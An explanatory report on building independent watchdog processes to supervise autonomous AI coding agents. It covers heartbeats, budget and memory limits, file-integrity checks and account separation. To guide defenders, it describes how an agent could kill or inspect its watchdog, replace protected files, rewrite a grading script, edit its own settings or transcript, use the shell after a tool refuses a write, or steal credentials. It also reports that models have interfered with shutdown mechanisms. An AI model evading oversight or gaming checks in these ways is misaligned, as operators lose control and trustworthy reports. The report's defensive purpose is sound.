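# Independent watchdog processes for autonomous AI agents

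## What is a watchdog process, and what does it check on an AI agent?

A watchdog process is a program that supervises another program from outside. It checks at short intervals whether the other program is running and staying within its limits. If a check fails, it alerts a person, pauses the program or kills it. Engineers have long used watchdogs for machines that nobody can attend to, such as space probes. The same idea now applies to autonomous AI agents, which write code, run commands and spend money for hours with no one watching.

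### The agent and the machine it runs on

An *agent* here is a language model running in a loop. The model calls a tool (a web search, a file edit, a shell command), reads the result and chooses its next step, without a person approving each one. The model itself only turns text into more text. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that sends it prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its files. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) illustrates the distinction with an example from the documentation of Anthropic's coding tool, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness also controls when a run may stop, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes, so a poor stopping rule can keep a model running for hours without useful results.

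A busy agent costs money because providers bill for every *token* the model reads or writes, a token being a unit of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The harness usually resends the run's history to the model at each step, so later steps tend to cost more than early ones.

The remaining terms come from operating systems. A *process* is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps separate from other programs' memory. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. It starts processes, allocates memory and processor time, and enforces permissions. Each process runs under an *account*, the operating-system user that determines which files and other processes it can access. A *process tree* is a process together with every process it started, directly or indirectly. Coding agents create large process trees. The harness starts a shell,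 the shell starts a test suite, and the test suite may start a database and a web server.

### From watchdog timers to process supervisors

The watchdog began as a circuit called a watchdog timer, which counts down from a set interval, typically between ten milliseconds and about a minute. A healthy program restarts the count before it reaches zero, which engineers call kicking or feeding the watchdog. If the program hangs, the count runs out and the circuit resets the computer. A missed restart is enough to trigger the reset, so the timer needs no information about what went wrong.

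On Linux, an ordinary program keeps the hardware watchdog from resetting the machine by writing to a special file, /dev/watchdog, at regular intervals. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) notes that in the basic setup, closing this file switches the watchdog off. An administrator may want that, but a crash also closes the file, which removes the protection when the machine needs it. Some drivers therefore switch the watchdog off only if the program writes the letter V immediately before closing the file. A stricter kernel option, "no way out", makes the timer impossible to stop once it has started. Some timers also give a warning before the reset. With a timeout of 60 seconds and a "pretimeout" of 10, an interrupt fires after 50 seconds, which leaves the system a little time to record what happened. Designers of watchdogs for AI agents also have to decide how to keep the agent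 from disabling the watchdog and how much to save before stopping the agent.

A process supervisor restarts a single failed program without resetting the whole computer. Bernstein's *daemontools*, a collection of Unix tools last released in 2001, includes a small program, supervise, that starts a service and restarts it if it dies. According to Bernstein's *The supervise program*, it also pauses for a second after each start, so that a service that exits immediately isn't restarted in a rapid loop. The kernel notifies the supervisor when the service dies. A parent process receives its child's ID when it creates the child and a signal when the child ends, according to Gentoo Wiki's *Daemontools encore*, so it doesn't have to guess which process is which.

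A service can also hang without dying. systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, handles this with a method borrowed from the hardware timer. The service sends a *heartbeat*, a signal at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Systemd Watchdog* gives a typical configuration for the kubelet, the program that looks after containers on each machine of a Kubernetes cluster. The kubelet sends its signal every 15 seconds, and if none arrives for 30 seconds, systemd kills the kubelet and can then restart it. An administrator can also have systemd reset the hardware timer regularly, so that the timer supervises systemd while systemd supervises the services.

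A watchdog, whether a circuit or software, has to be independent of what it watches. The *watchdog supervision* entry in arc42's online software quality reference describes a monitor in a separate "failure domain", so that it can still act when the supervised component has stopped responding.

### What is new with an AI agent

A watchdog timer assumes that a program is working if it keeps signalling. That assumption was never quite safe, since a Linux program can reset the timer on schedule while the services around it fail. It is much weaker for an AI agent. An agent stuck in a loop still sends every heartbeat on time, and its memory use may be steady and its calls may return without errors, even though it is repeating the same work at someone's expense.

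In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, describes leaving OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on a Mac Mini at home during two weeks in Europe in the summer of 2026. The agent got stuck reviewing the same data in a loop, and the account automatically topped up by $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. Albergotti had set no limit on the top-ups and, with a poor connection, was not checking the machine. The bill was just under $500. A business can lose far more in less time. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarizes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop without any attacker being involved. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted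 live business transactions.

Most agent frameworks let a developer cap the number of turns, but some agent code contains loops that no such cap covers. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for these loops in the source code of 6,549 agent projects. An automatic analyser flagged 74 places, and the researchers manually confirmed 68 of them, spread over 47 projects. In one project, bisheng, the code calls the model again for as long as its replies ask for a tool, and adds each web-search request to the history sent with the next call. If the model keeps asking for searches, nothing in that code ends the loop, and the growing history makes each call more expensive. The 47 projects are under one percent of those searched, but the analyser finds only loops that are visible in source code. The study explicitly excluded agents whose code is sound but which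 still make no progress.

*DeLoop* (2026) provides some evidence for that kind of agent. It compares runs that contain repeated actions with runs that don't, in settings where the model works from a shortened history. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. The much smaller Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, and on one set of coding tasks its looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average and added about 11,000 tokens. These figures do not show that loops cause failure, since a hard task may well cause both looping and failure, but a watchdog can use repeated actions as a warning either way.

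Besides looping, agents bring a new risk that they will stop their own supervisor. A web server has no reason to run a kill command, but an agent with a shell can list the processes on its machine, stop them and edit their settings, as far as its account allows. It could do this without hostile intent, because a supervisor can look like a stray program that is using up memory. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and found that whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the full authority of the user who started the agent. It also found no limits inside the agents on processes, memory, files or tokens, though a sandbox around the whole agent can narrow its reach. Most of the paper's 116 verdicts rest on analysis of documentation and design, but some findings come from experiments on Claude Code,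 OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. One that bears directly on supervision is that an agent's tool can report that it has stopped a task while the underlying process keeps running, because the task's identifier belongs to a wrapper around the process.

### The overnight agent and its four checks

The rest of this report uses the example of an operator who leaves a coding agent to repair failing tests overnight on a Linux server. The harness and everything it starts run under one account, and the watchdog runs under another so that the agent cannot alter or stop it. The operator limits the agent to $20 of model use and 8 GiB of memory. The harness sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds.

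Three files on the server are *protected files*, which the agent may read but is not meant to change. One contains the agent's rules about what it may do. Another contains the watchdog's settings, including the $20 and 8 GiB values. The third is the script that grades the tests. The agent may have the strongest incentive to change this one, since rewriting it would let the agent pass every test without repairing anything.

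The watchdog repeatedly observes something about the agent, checks it against a limit or a trusted record, and acts if the check fails. There are four kinds of check.

| Check | What the watchdog observes | Requirement for the overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness and progress | Heartbeats, and signs that the work is moving forward | A heartbeat every 30 seconds, and no long run of repeated work |
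| Resources | Memory, processor time and number of processes across the process tree | At most 8 GiB of memory |
| Budget | Tokens used and what they cost | At most $20 |
| File integrity | The current contents of the protected files, against a trusted record | No change to any of the three |

None of these checks can replace another. Albergotti's agent would have passed the liveness half of the first check, and very likely the resource and file checks, but failed on progress and budget. An agent that rewrites the grading script while spending $3 and using modest memory fails only on file integrity. A test suite that leaks memory may push the server over 8 GiB while the model is idle and costs nothing.

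Plain code should make the comparison, because a model that has misread its situation will also misreport it when asked how the work is going. *What makes a harness a harness* recommends checking the real state deterministically instead of trusting the model's report. A watchdog can do this easily for sums of money, byte counts and file contents, since a short program can read them directly. Progress is harder to measure and needs more than a single number.

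The watchdog's response depends on which check failed. A single late heartbeat may need only an alert. If the agent overspends, the watchdog should cut off its access to the model. If a process tree is using up the server's memory, the watchdog may have to kill it immediately.

### Watchdogs, gateways and access rules

A watchdog responds to what an agent has already done. It can stop the agent from doing more and can sometimes undo the damage, but it can't prevent the first over-limit call or forbidden edit. Other safeguards can block an action before it happens. A *gateway* is a service that all of the agent's model or tool calls must pass through, and it can refuse them. An *access rule*, such as a file permission, makes the kernel refuse an operation to a given account. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, classifies earlier work similarly, with separate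 categories for behaviour monitoring, gateways with policy checks, and access control.

The timing matters more when the harm happens faster. In the case that Help Net Security reported, the agent spent roughly $3.30 a call and $14 a second. At that rate, the overnight agent's $20 would last about a second and a half. A watchdog that read the bill every 30 seconds could find more than $400 gone, whereas a gateway that compared each call with the remaining balance would allow about six calls and refuse the next. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar design. Every model and tool call goes through a gateway, which keeps a ledger of tokens and separately enforces limits on the number of calls, on the length of each call and on the whole run. The agent may revise its plan for a piece of work, but it cannot create new pieces with their own budgets.

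A watchdog is still useful alongside a good gateway, because a gateway covers only the path it sits on. Li and colleagues found that an agent can use the shell to make a write that its file tool refuses, because the check applies only to that tool and not to the whole process. A gateway for model calls likewise can't detect a test suite that leaks memory or a harness that has hung and makes no calls. A watchdog that reads the state of the machine can find the changed file or the process using too much memory, whatever caused it.

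Real systems mix the two, and in a given product they can be hard to tell apart. *guardscope* lists ClawSentry, a monitoring system that works through a gateway, and AgentSight, which matches the traffic between an agent and its model against kernel events. On the overnight server, a gateway blocks calls once the $20 is spent, file permissions stop the agent's account from writing to the three protected files, and the kernel enforces the 8 GiB memory limit. The watchdog looks for missing heartbeats and stalled work, which none of those safeguards can detect. It also checks that the bill, memory use and protected files are as they should be, in case an operator has misconfigured a safeguard or the agent has found a way around it.

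## Why put the watchdog in a separate process with separate permissions?

Running the overnight agent's watchdog as its own process protects it from the harness's failures, and running it under its own account protects it from what the agent does. The simplest alternative is a background thread inside the harness that checks the clock and the bill every few seconds. It needs no installation and can read the harness's own counters, but it stops working in many of the situations that call for a watchdog. The protection from a separate process and account depends on a few operating-system rules about memory, signals and files, and an operator has to know those rules to understand its limits.

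### A monitor inside the harness

The threads of a process share its memory and end when it ends, so if the harness crashes, a monitor inside it stops too and sends no alert. A hang can be just as bad, because many harnesses use Python or JavaScript, where one badly placed long operation can hold up the rest of the process, including the monitor's timer.

When a Linux server runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process. Li and colleagues note that the kernel chooses the process by its own heuristics, so a shortage elsewhere on the machine can end a harness in the middle of a task. On the overnight server, a test suite that leaks memory could lead the kernel to kill the harness, along with the monitor inside it. The kernel might kill a separate watchdog too, but it tends to kill processes that use a lot of memory, and an administrator can exempt a small watchdog.

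A monitor inside the harness also keeps its limits in memory that other code can change. A faulty extension loaded into the harness could overwrite the $20 limit, or the running total that the monitor compares with it. Separate processes prevent this. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how with a simplified machine. The processor stores the lowest memory address the running program may use and the size of the range that starts there. Hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers. The processor allows them to be changed only while a certain bit is on, and that bit is on only while the supervisor program, which corresponds to today's kernel, is running. Modern processors use tables of small memory blocks instead of a single range, but they still prevent the harness from corrupting the watchdog's memory.

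### A separate process under the same account

A watchdog in its own process survives a crash or hang of the harness, which is enough protection against many failures. Any separate program that monitored the bill could have stopped the looping agent that Albergotti left at home, whatever account the program ran under. But if the watchdog and the agent share an account, the kernel will usually let an agent with shell access interfere with the watchdog.

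It can do so most directly with a *signal*, a short notice that one process asks the kernel to deliver to another. Some signals end the process that receives them. According to the Linux manual's *kill(2)* page, a process may send a signal only if it is privileged or if its real or effective user ID equals the target's real or saved user ID. A user ID is the number that identifies an account. A process carries several copies so that certain programs can switch accounts temporarily, but in an ordinary process the copies are identical. In practice, then, any process may kill any other process running under the same account.

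An agent could kill a watchdog running under the same account without targeting it. The kill call accepts −1 in place of a process number, which sends the signal to every process the caller has permission to signal, except process 1 and the caller itself. An agent that used this to stop leftover test servers would also kill the watchdog.

The agent could also tamper with the watchdog while it runs. Debuggers read and change another program's memory through an interface called ptrace. According to the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page, the rule for using it is stricter than the one for signals. All the target's user and group IDs must match the caller's, unless the caller has a special privilege. Two processes run by the same account normally meet this requirement. The documentation for *Yama*, an optional Linux kernel security module, calls a single user's ability to examine the memory and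 running state of all their processes a troubling weakness. Where Yama is active, its default setting lets a process attach only to its own descendants or to a process that has explicitly allowed it.

Yama gives a same-account watchdog only limited protection. If the harness starts the watchdog, the watchdog is its descendant, so Yama lets the harness attach to it. If the watchdog tries to protect itself by moving into a new user namespace (a kernel feature that gives a group of processes their own set of user IDs and privileges), it loses Yama's protection against other processes of its account. Yama restricts attaching, but not signals or milder forms of inspection, such as reading another process's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. Li and colleagues found that a process could read the environment of another process of the same user under Claude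 Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When they asked a model to read such a secret, it printed the secret in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI it masked the secret each time, although nothing in the harness forced it to.

Something also has to restart the watchdog if it is killed. If the harness started the watchdog, the restart depends on the program under supervision. A service manager that runs under the agent's account is little better, because the agent can use it to stop the watchdog. The system-wide systemd is safer because it runs as process 1 with administrator rights, and the kernel delivers to process 1 only those signals for which it has installed handlers. On the overnight server, systemd should therefore start the harness and the watchdog as two unrelated services. Even so, if they shared an account, the agent could kill the watchdog each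 time it restarted, or edit its settings so that it restarted with a limit of $2,000.

### A separate account

Giving the watchdog its own account removes the agent's permission to signal it. An operator can test this safely by sending signal 0 from the agent's account to the watchdog's process ID. Signal 0 delivers nothing but still triggers the permission check, so the call should fail with EPERM, the error for missing permission. The ptrace rule also stops the agent from inspecting the watchdog, since their user IDs no longer match.

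The signal rule also applies in the other direction, so a watchdog running under an ordinary second account cannot kill the agent. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate permissions called *capabilities*. One of them, CAP_KILL, lets a process signal processes of other accounts. The operator can grant the watchdog this one capability, or allow it to stop the agent's service through systemd.

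Running the whole watchdog as root would also work, but it would violate Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. A bug in a watchdog that has only CAP_KILL may kill the wrong process, while a bug in one with full root rights may delete the repository it was monitoring.

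Files follow a different rule. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page, each file has three sets of permissions, for its owner, its group and everybody else, and the kernel uses the set that fits the calling process. Each set has separate permissions for reading, writing and executing the file. The agent's account needs to be able to read the protected files but must not be able to write to them. It must not own them either, because an owner can change the permissions at any time.

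The directory that contains a protected file needs protection too. A process needs write permission on that directory to delete, rename or replace the file, regardless of the file's own permissions. (Shared directories such as /tmp are an exception, because Linux also checks ownership there.) An agent that cannot write to its rules file, but can write to the directory containing it, can therefore move the file and put another in its place under the same name. The grading script is the protected file most exposed to this, because test scripts usually sit in the repository that the agent has to edit. The operator should keep the script in a directory owned by the watchdog's account and make sure that the agent cannot write to any directory above that one. The watchdog's program, logs, systemd service file and any backups need the same protection.

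For the overnight server, the permissions come to this:

| Account | Repository under repair | Three protected files | Agent's processes | Watchdog's process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | Read and write | Read | Signal and inspect | No signals or inspection |
| Watchdog's account | Read | Read and write | Signal, through CAP_KILL | Signal and inspect |
| Root | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

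### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, contains a table like this, with the parties that act in the rows and the things they act on in the columns. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel was concerned that a user with legitimate access, who could write and run any program, might use that freedom to take over the operating system. A coding agent with a shell has the same opportunities, whether or not it has that aim.

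Anderson proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a real system, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, fell short. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. If the operating system itself were counted as the monitor, the monitor would contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken into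 the system in security exercises, so it was evidently not tamper-proof either.

A watchdog under its own account can come close to two of these requirements. The account boundary guards it against tampering, and a watchdog that only reads a few numbers and compares them with limits can be very short. Shortness matters in protection software because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, a flaw that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use. Normal users don't try unwanted paths, so someone has to find the flaw by reading the code line by line. A watchdog that loads plug-ins, serves a web dashboard and queries a language model is too complex to check that way.

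A watchdog doesn't meet the requirement to check every access, because it looks at the agent only at intervals. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Warden* that an agent can start a script that finishes within milliseconds, before a polling monitor has looked. Their system uses a Linux feature called eBPF to attach small programs to kernel events and record processes as they start and end, and ordinary files as processes read, write and rename them. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of events that the agent software's own trace had missed, running from one process to another through a file. Workloads took between 0.2 and 3.5 percent longer with it running, a small enough slowdown for a server like the one in the example. However, Agent-Warden only records activity and doesn't refuse any access.

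The Linux kernel poorly meets Anderson's size requirement because it has tens of millions of lines of source code. Still, it is a far better monitor than the model's own instructions. Li and colleagues graded common agent defences by Anderson's three requirements, and rules written into the system prompt failed all of them. The model may not follow the rules, hostile text arriving through the same input can override them, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will apply them. Sandboxes around the whole agent passed all three requirements. That grade is generous for a sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel, because Li and colleagues asked whether someone can check the *policy* in advance, while Anderson wanted complete tests of the mechanism that enforces it.

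### What privilege separation did for OpenSSH

The best evidence that the account boundary works on ordinary Unix systems comes from OpenSSH, the program that most Linux servers use for remote login. Its server used to need root rights throughout each connection, so one bug in the code that handled network data could give an intruder control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the server into two processes. A small monitor keeps the root rights, while a child process without them handles all the network traffic and sends the monitor a request when it needs something privileged done, such as checking a password.

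Before the user logs in, the child runs under a user ID that nothing else uses and can access only an empty directory in which it cannot create files. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes with the stage of the connection. During the first key exchange, for instance, the child may make only two kinds of request, and the monitor shuts down if it receives any other. The child can request a signature on a message but can never obtain the signing key. The user-ID rules that protect the watchdog also prevent an intruder who fully controls the child from signaling or tracing the monitor.

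Provos and colleagues reviewed serious flaws found in OpenSSH and in zlib, a library it relies on. They concluded that privilege separation contained them, including some that were unknown when they designed it. About two thirds of the code, counting libraries, now ran without privilege. From this they estimated that two thirds of future bugs would not give an intruder extra rights, though the estimate assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. They changed only about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, up from 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

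Provos and colleagues suggest that the monitor could track the child's processor time and other resource use and terminate the child when it passes a threshold, which would make the monitor a watchdog. The login child is only partly comparable to a coding agent, because it has a narrow job and needs almost nothing from the machine, whereas a coding agent needs a repository, compilers, test databases and usually the internet. An operator can give the agent's account fewer permissions than a developer's but can't confine it to an empty directory, so the overnight agent could still do a lot of damage to its own repository without touching the watchdog.

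OpenSSH also shows why the channel between the two processes needs protection. An intruder who controls the child can send the monitor malformed requests to try to trigger a bug, so Provos and colleagues insist on strict checks and a small number of request types. A watchdog has a similar channel wherever it reads something the agent can write, including heartbeats, logs and the repository. A heartbeat should therefore be a short message in a fixed format. The watchdog should also avoid running anything from the agent's files under its own account. Even a harmless-looking command such as "git status" can be unsafe, because a repository's settings can name programs for Git to run. For this reason, Git refuses by default to work in a repository that belongs to another user, and an operator who turns off that refusal to make the watchdog easier to run removes this protection.

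### What coding agents can do by default

Few coding agents start with anything like this separation. By default, they run with all of their user's permissions, so they can interfere with a watchdog that the same user starts.

The experiments by Li and colleagues also show that an agent can write to files used to supervise it. Each of the three tools has a bypass mode that skips requests for approval, which makes it tempting for overnight runs. In that mode, all three agents could write to their own settings file, in five of five runs each. Gemini CLI's agent could do so even in a more restricted mode that approves only file edits. The experiments don't show whether the running program adopts the change. Claude Code and Codex CLI also let the agent rewrite the transcript of its own session, which is often the only record of what it did. Codex CLI can have a second model review risky actions,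 but it stores the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

Agents also use the shell in practice to get around a file tool that refuses a write. When Gemini CLI ran with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The researchers had asked for the file, so this is persistence with an assigned task and no evidence of a wish to escape control. But a watchdog can also get in the way of an assigned task, and an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may treat a watchdog the same way. Li and colleagues tested whether boundaries hold, not how often agents cross them unasked. In 2025 and 2026, however, models interfered with mechanisms for stopping them and left their test environments without being asked to.

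On a developer's own machine, it makes more sense to move the agent to a new account than to move the watchdog. The watchdog can then run under the developer's account or a third one, and the agent can't reach the developer's mail, browser sessions or login keys. This is somewhat inconvenient because the developer's and agent's accounts have to share the repository, and the agent needs its own, narrower credentials for any service it uses.

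### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

An operator who wants stronger separation than a second account provides can put the agent inside a stronger boundary and leave the watchdog outside. A *container* is a group of processes that runs on the ordinary kernel but has its own view of the files, processes and network. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, controlled by a program called a hypervisor. The watchdog can also run on a different computer or be a hardware timer. Each boundary in the table adds to the protection of the one above it.

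| Boundary | What the watchdog withstands | What it still shares with the agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: same process | Errors that the harness itself handles | Memory, crashes, hangs, account | Almost nothing |
| Separate process, same account | Crashes, hangs and memory corruption in the harness | Account, files, kernel, machine | A second program to start and restart |
| Separate process, other account | Kill commands, inspection and file edits from the agent's account | Kernel, root account, the machine's memory and disk | Setting up accounts, file ownership and one capability |
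| Agent in a container | Most actions by an administrator inside the container, if it has its own user namespace | Kernel, hardware | Preparing the container and choosing what to expose to it |
| Agent in a virtual machine | An agent that controls its own kernel | Hypervisor, hardware | Memory for a second system, and a poorer view of the agent |
| Separate computer or hardware timer | A crash or takeover of the entire server | Network or wiring, and any shared credentials | Another device, with coarser checks and controls |

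The condition about user namespaces follows from the signal rule, which requires a privileged process to have CAP_KILL in the target's user namespace. An agent with root rights in a container that has its own user namespace holds CAP_KILL only in that namespace, so it cannot signal a watchdog outside. Docker doesn't create a separate user namespace by default. Root inside the container then has the same user ID as root on the server, and the watchdog's protection depends on the container's other restrictions.

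The column of shared things deserves the most attention. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise mechanisms that several users share and depend on, because each one is a possible path between those users. By that measure a separate computer is best, but using separate machines for separate applications was a major expense for the Air Force, one that Anderson's panel hoped to cut. A small second computer is cheap today. In exchange for more separation, the operator mostly loses information. From outside a virtual machine, a watchdog can read the machine's total memory use, but it normally needs a helper program inside to see processes and files, and an agent with root rights there can alter the helper. A hardware timer receives only heartbeats and can only reset the machine.

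For the overnight agent, a second account is a reasonable choice because the watchdog can then read the agent's processes, memory use and files directly. If the agent is likely to need root rights, a virtual machine is a better choice, though the watchdog will see less of what the agent does. An operator can also combine the two approaches, with a local watchdog making the detailed checks and something off the machine, such as the gateway, able to cut off model calls.

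### Where the separation fails

Everything above assumes that the agent has only the rights of its own account. Administrator rights would remove the boundary. Root bypasses all restrictions on file access, as the Linux manual's *path_resolution* page explains, and it can normally signal and inspect other accounts' processes. An operator can grant these rights unintentionally. Coding agents often need to install packages, so people let them run commands as root through sudo without a password. Agents may also need to start a test database in a container, so people add the agent's account to the docker group, whose members can start a container with full access to the server's files. The overnight operator can avoid granting either kind of access by installing the packages and starting the database beforehand.

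Credentials can also undo the separation completely. If the agent can read a key that logs in to the watchdog's account, it has all of the watchdog's permissions. A key to the cloud provider's control panel would let it stop the server, and a billing key could let it raise the $20 limit. These keys are often in configuration files, shell histories and the environment variables that Li and colleagues found readable. Before the run, the operator should log in as the agent and look for them. For the most consequential changes, Saltzer and Schroeder suggest a lock with two keys in separate hands, so that no single accident or deception opens it. For example, raising the budget overnight could require both the watchdog's account and a person.

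Separate accounts also don't stop the agent from using up resources the two programs share. An agent that fills the disk or starts thousands of processes can leave the watchdog unable to write its log or run on time, without exceeding its permissions. Provos and colleagues put such attacks outside the scope of privilege separation and recommend limits on the number of processes and open files.

The last assumption is that the kernel is sound. Provos and colleagues state this assumption for OpenSSH, and Cui and colleagues state it for Agent-Warden, which also requires that the agent has not already gained kernel-level rights. An agent that exploits a kernel flaw gets past the accounts, the file permissions, an ordinary container and any monitor inside the kernel, all at once. Prompt security updates and a filter on the kernel functions that the agent's account may call make this less likely.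 If an agent does take over the kernel, only a boundary that doesn't depend on that kernel still holds, which means a virtual machine around the agent or a watchdog on another computer.

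## How does a watchdog tell a working agent from a stuck one?

A watchdog needs separate signals to tell whether the agent's process exists, whether it responds, and whether its work is progressing. The kernel's process table reliably shows whether the process exists, and a heartbeat is decent evidence that it responds. To judge progress, the watchdog has to look at what the work has produced, and its judgment will sometimes be wrong.

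| Question | Signal | What may still be wrong when the signal looks healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the process exist? | The kernel's process table | The process may have hung |
| Does it respond? | A heartbeat | The agent may be repeating itself or waiting for a reply that will never come |
| Is it making progress? | Output the watchdog observes for itself, such as new commits or newly passing tests | The output may be worthless |

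Even the existence check fails if the watchdog checks the wrong thing. Gas Town's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain*, a design document for a system that runs teams of coding agents, describes a bug in which the supervisor checked whether an agent's terminal session existed. The session could outlive the Claude process inside it, so a dead agent counted as running, and the leftover session blocked its restart.

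The best measure of progress on the overnight server is the number of tests that still fail according to the protected grading script. The tests run the agent's code, so the script needs a third account with few permissions. A new commit is easier to detect, since the watchdog doesn't have to run Git and can just read the file where Git records a branch's latest commit. But a commit is weaker evidence of progress, because an agent can commit a change that fixes nothing.

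Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, builds the same distinction into a framework for supervising agents across an organisation's computers. The program that runs tasks on each computer sends heartbeats, and operators can look up when it last reported. Hong argues that a heartbeat establishes only that the program has reported recently. Operators track each task separately, with its own number and evidence. In one case, a receipt from the inventory service confirmed that an agent had read eight inventory entries. AZOWL's 28 synthetic test runs concern delegation and approval, so they don't show how well operators spot stuck agents this way.

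### Why a stuck agent can keep sending heartbeats

Many programs send heartbeats from a background thread that does nothing else. If the harness's main thread is waiting for a model reply that will never arrive, the background thread still sends its signal every 30 seconds. This heartbeat shows that the process exists and can still run code, which is not much more than the process table shows.

Ordinary server software often fails this way. In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) examined 100 serious failures in five widely used programs, including the Apache web server and the Cassandra database. They chose only cases where part of a program failed and the process survived. In 48 cases, some function was stuck while the part that answers heartbeats could still respond on time. In 68, the program did not recover until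 someone restarted or repaired it. The sample leaves out crashes, so it can't show what share of all failures a heartbeat would miss.

Lou and colleagues then built OmegaGen, a tool that generates better checks from a program's source code. The checks regularly run reduced copies of the program's riskier operations, such as writing a record to disk. They detected 20 of 22 reproduced failures, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds, while the best hand-written detector found 11. A harness could similarly run a harmless tool call every few minutes. That would expose a full disk or a broken tool runner, but not a model that keeps choosing the same useless step, because the harness would still be working correctly.

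Sending the heartbeat from the main loop makes it more informative. systemd's *sd_event_set_watchdog(3)* describes a helper that sends the signal only at the start of each pass through a program's event loop, the cycle in which the program handles one event after another. If one event takes too long, the signal is late, and systemd may end the program. In an agent, a step that hangs also stops the heartbeat, but a healthy model call that takes several minutes may stop it too.

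### How systemd's keep-alive works

On the overnight server, the operator could have systemd check the harness's heartbeats, with a limit of 90 seconds. According to the systemd manual, the mechanism then works as follows:

1. The operator writes WatchdogSec=90 in the harness's service file. The default is 0, which leaves the mechanism off.
2. systemd starts the harness and passes it the limit in an environment variable, WATCHDOG_USEC, as 90,000,000 microseconds.
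3. When start-up is complete, the clock starts. The harness must now send systemd the message WATCHDOG=1 at regular intervals. systemd's *sd_watchdog_enabled(3)* recommends sending it every half of the limit, so a heartbeat every 30 seconds is frequent enough.
4. By default, systemd accepts the message only from the service's main process. The operator can open this to every process in the service, but then a script started by the agent could send the message on behalf of a harness that has hung.
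5. If more than 90 seconds pass between two messages, systemd marks the service as failed and sends it SIGABRT. This signal normally ends a program and lets the kernel save a copy of its memory, which helps a developer find out where it hung. If the process is still there after a further time limit, systemd sends SIGKILL, which no process can ignore.
6. systemd starts the harness again if the service file tells it to.

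### Timeouts and false alarms

No timeout can perfectly separate slow programs from dead ones. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied this problem for computers that exchange messages with no upper limit on how long a message or a processing step may take. If one computer goes silent, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. They therefore used two properties to describe failure detectors that make mistakes. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every computer that has crashed. *Accuracy* limits how often it suspects computers that haven't crashed.

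A detector can easily be complete by suspecting every process, or avoid false alarms by suspecting none. A timeout trades one property against the other. Chandra and Toueg outline a scheme in which, if a suspected process turns out to be alive, the detector withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that process. In many real systems, this eventually stops the false alarms, at least for long enough to get the work done.

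When the watchdog and the harness run on the same server, the watchdog can check the process table to see whether the harness has crashed, which removes most of this uncertainty. The uncertainty remains when the harness is waiting for a model on a provider's computers, because there is usually no firm upper limit on how long a reply may take.

Suppose the harness sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and the watchdog checks every 10 seconds and declares the agent dead after 90 seconds of silence. If the harness crashes right after a heartbeat, the watchdog must wait the full 90 seconds, plus up to 10 more for its next check. It therefore finds any crash within about 100 seconds. If the harness crashes just before its next heartbeat is due, 30 seconds of silence have already passed, so the watchdog needs only 60 to 70 seconds more.

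Now suppose that the main loop sends the heartbeat, and that one model call in 1,000 blocks it for longer than 100 seconds. If the agent makes 500 calls during the night, the chance of at least one false kill is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

Calls that take between 60 and 100 seconds can also cause a false kill if they start late in the interval between two heartbeats, so the true risk is somewhat higher. But the formula treats calls as independent, and slow calls tend to cluster when a provider is overloaded, which would concentrate the false kills in fewer nights.

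A longer timeout greatly reduces the risk. If the operator allows 10 minutes of silence, and only one call in 100,000 blocks the heartbeat for that long, the risk falls to about 0.5%. The watchdog may then take 10 minutes to detect a hang, which is a small loss in an eight-hour run. It can still detect a crash within seconds from the process table.

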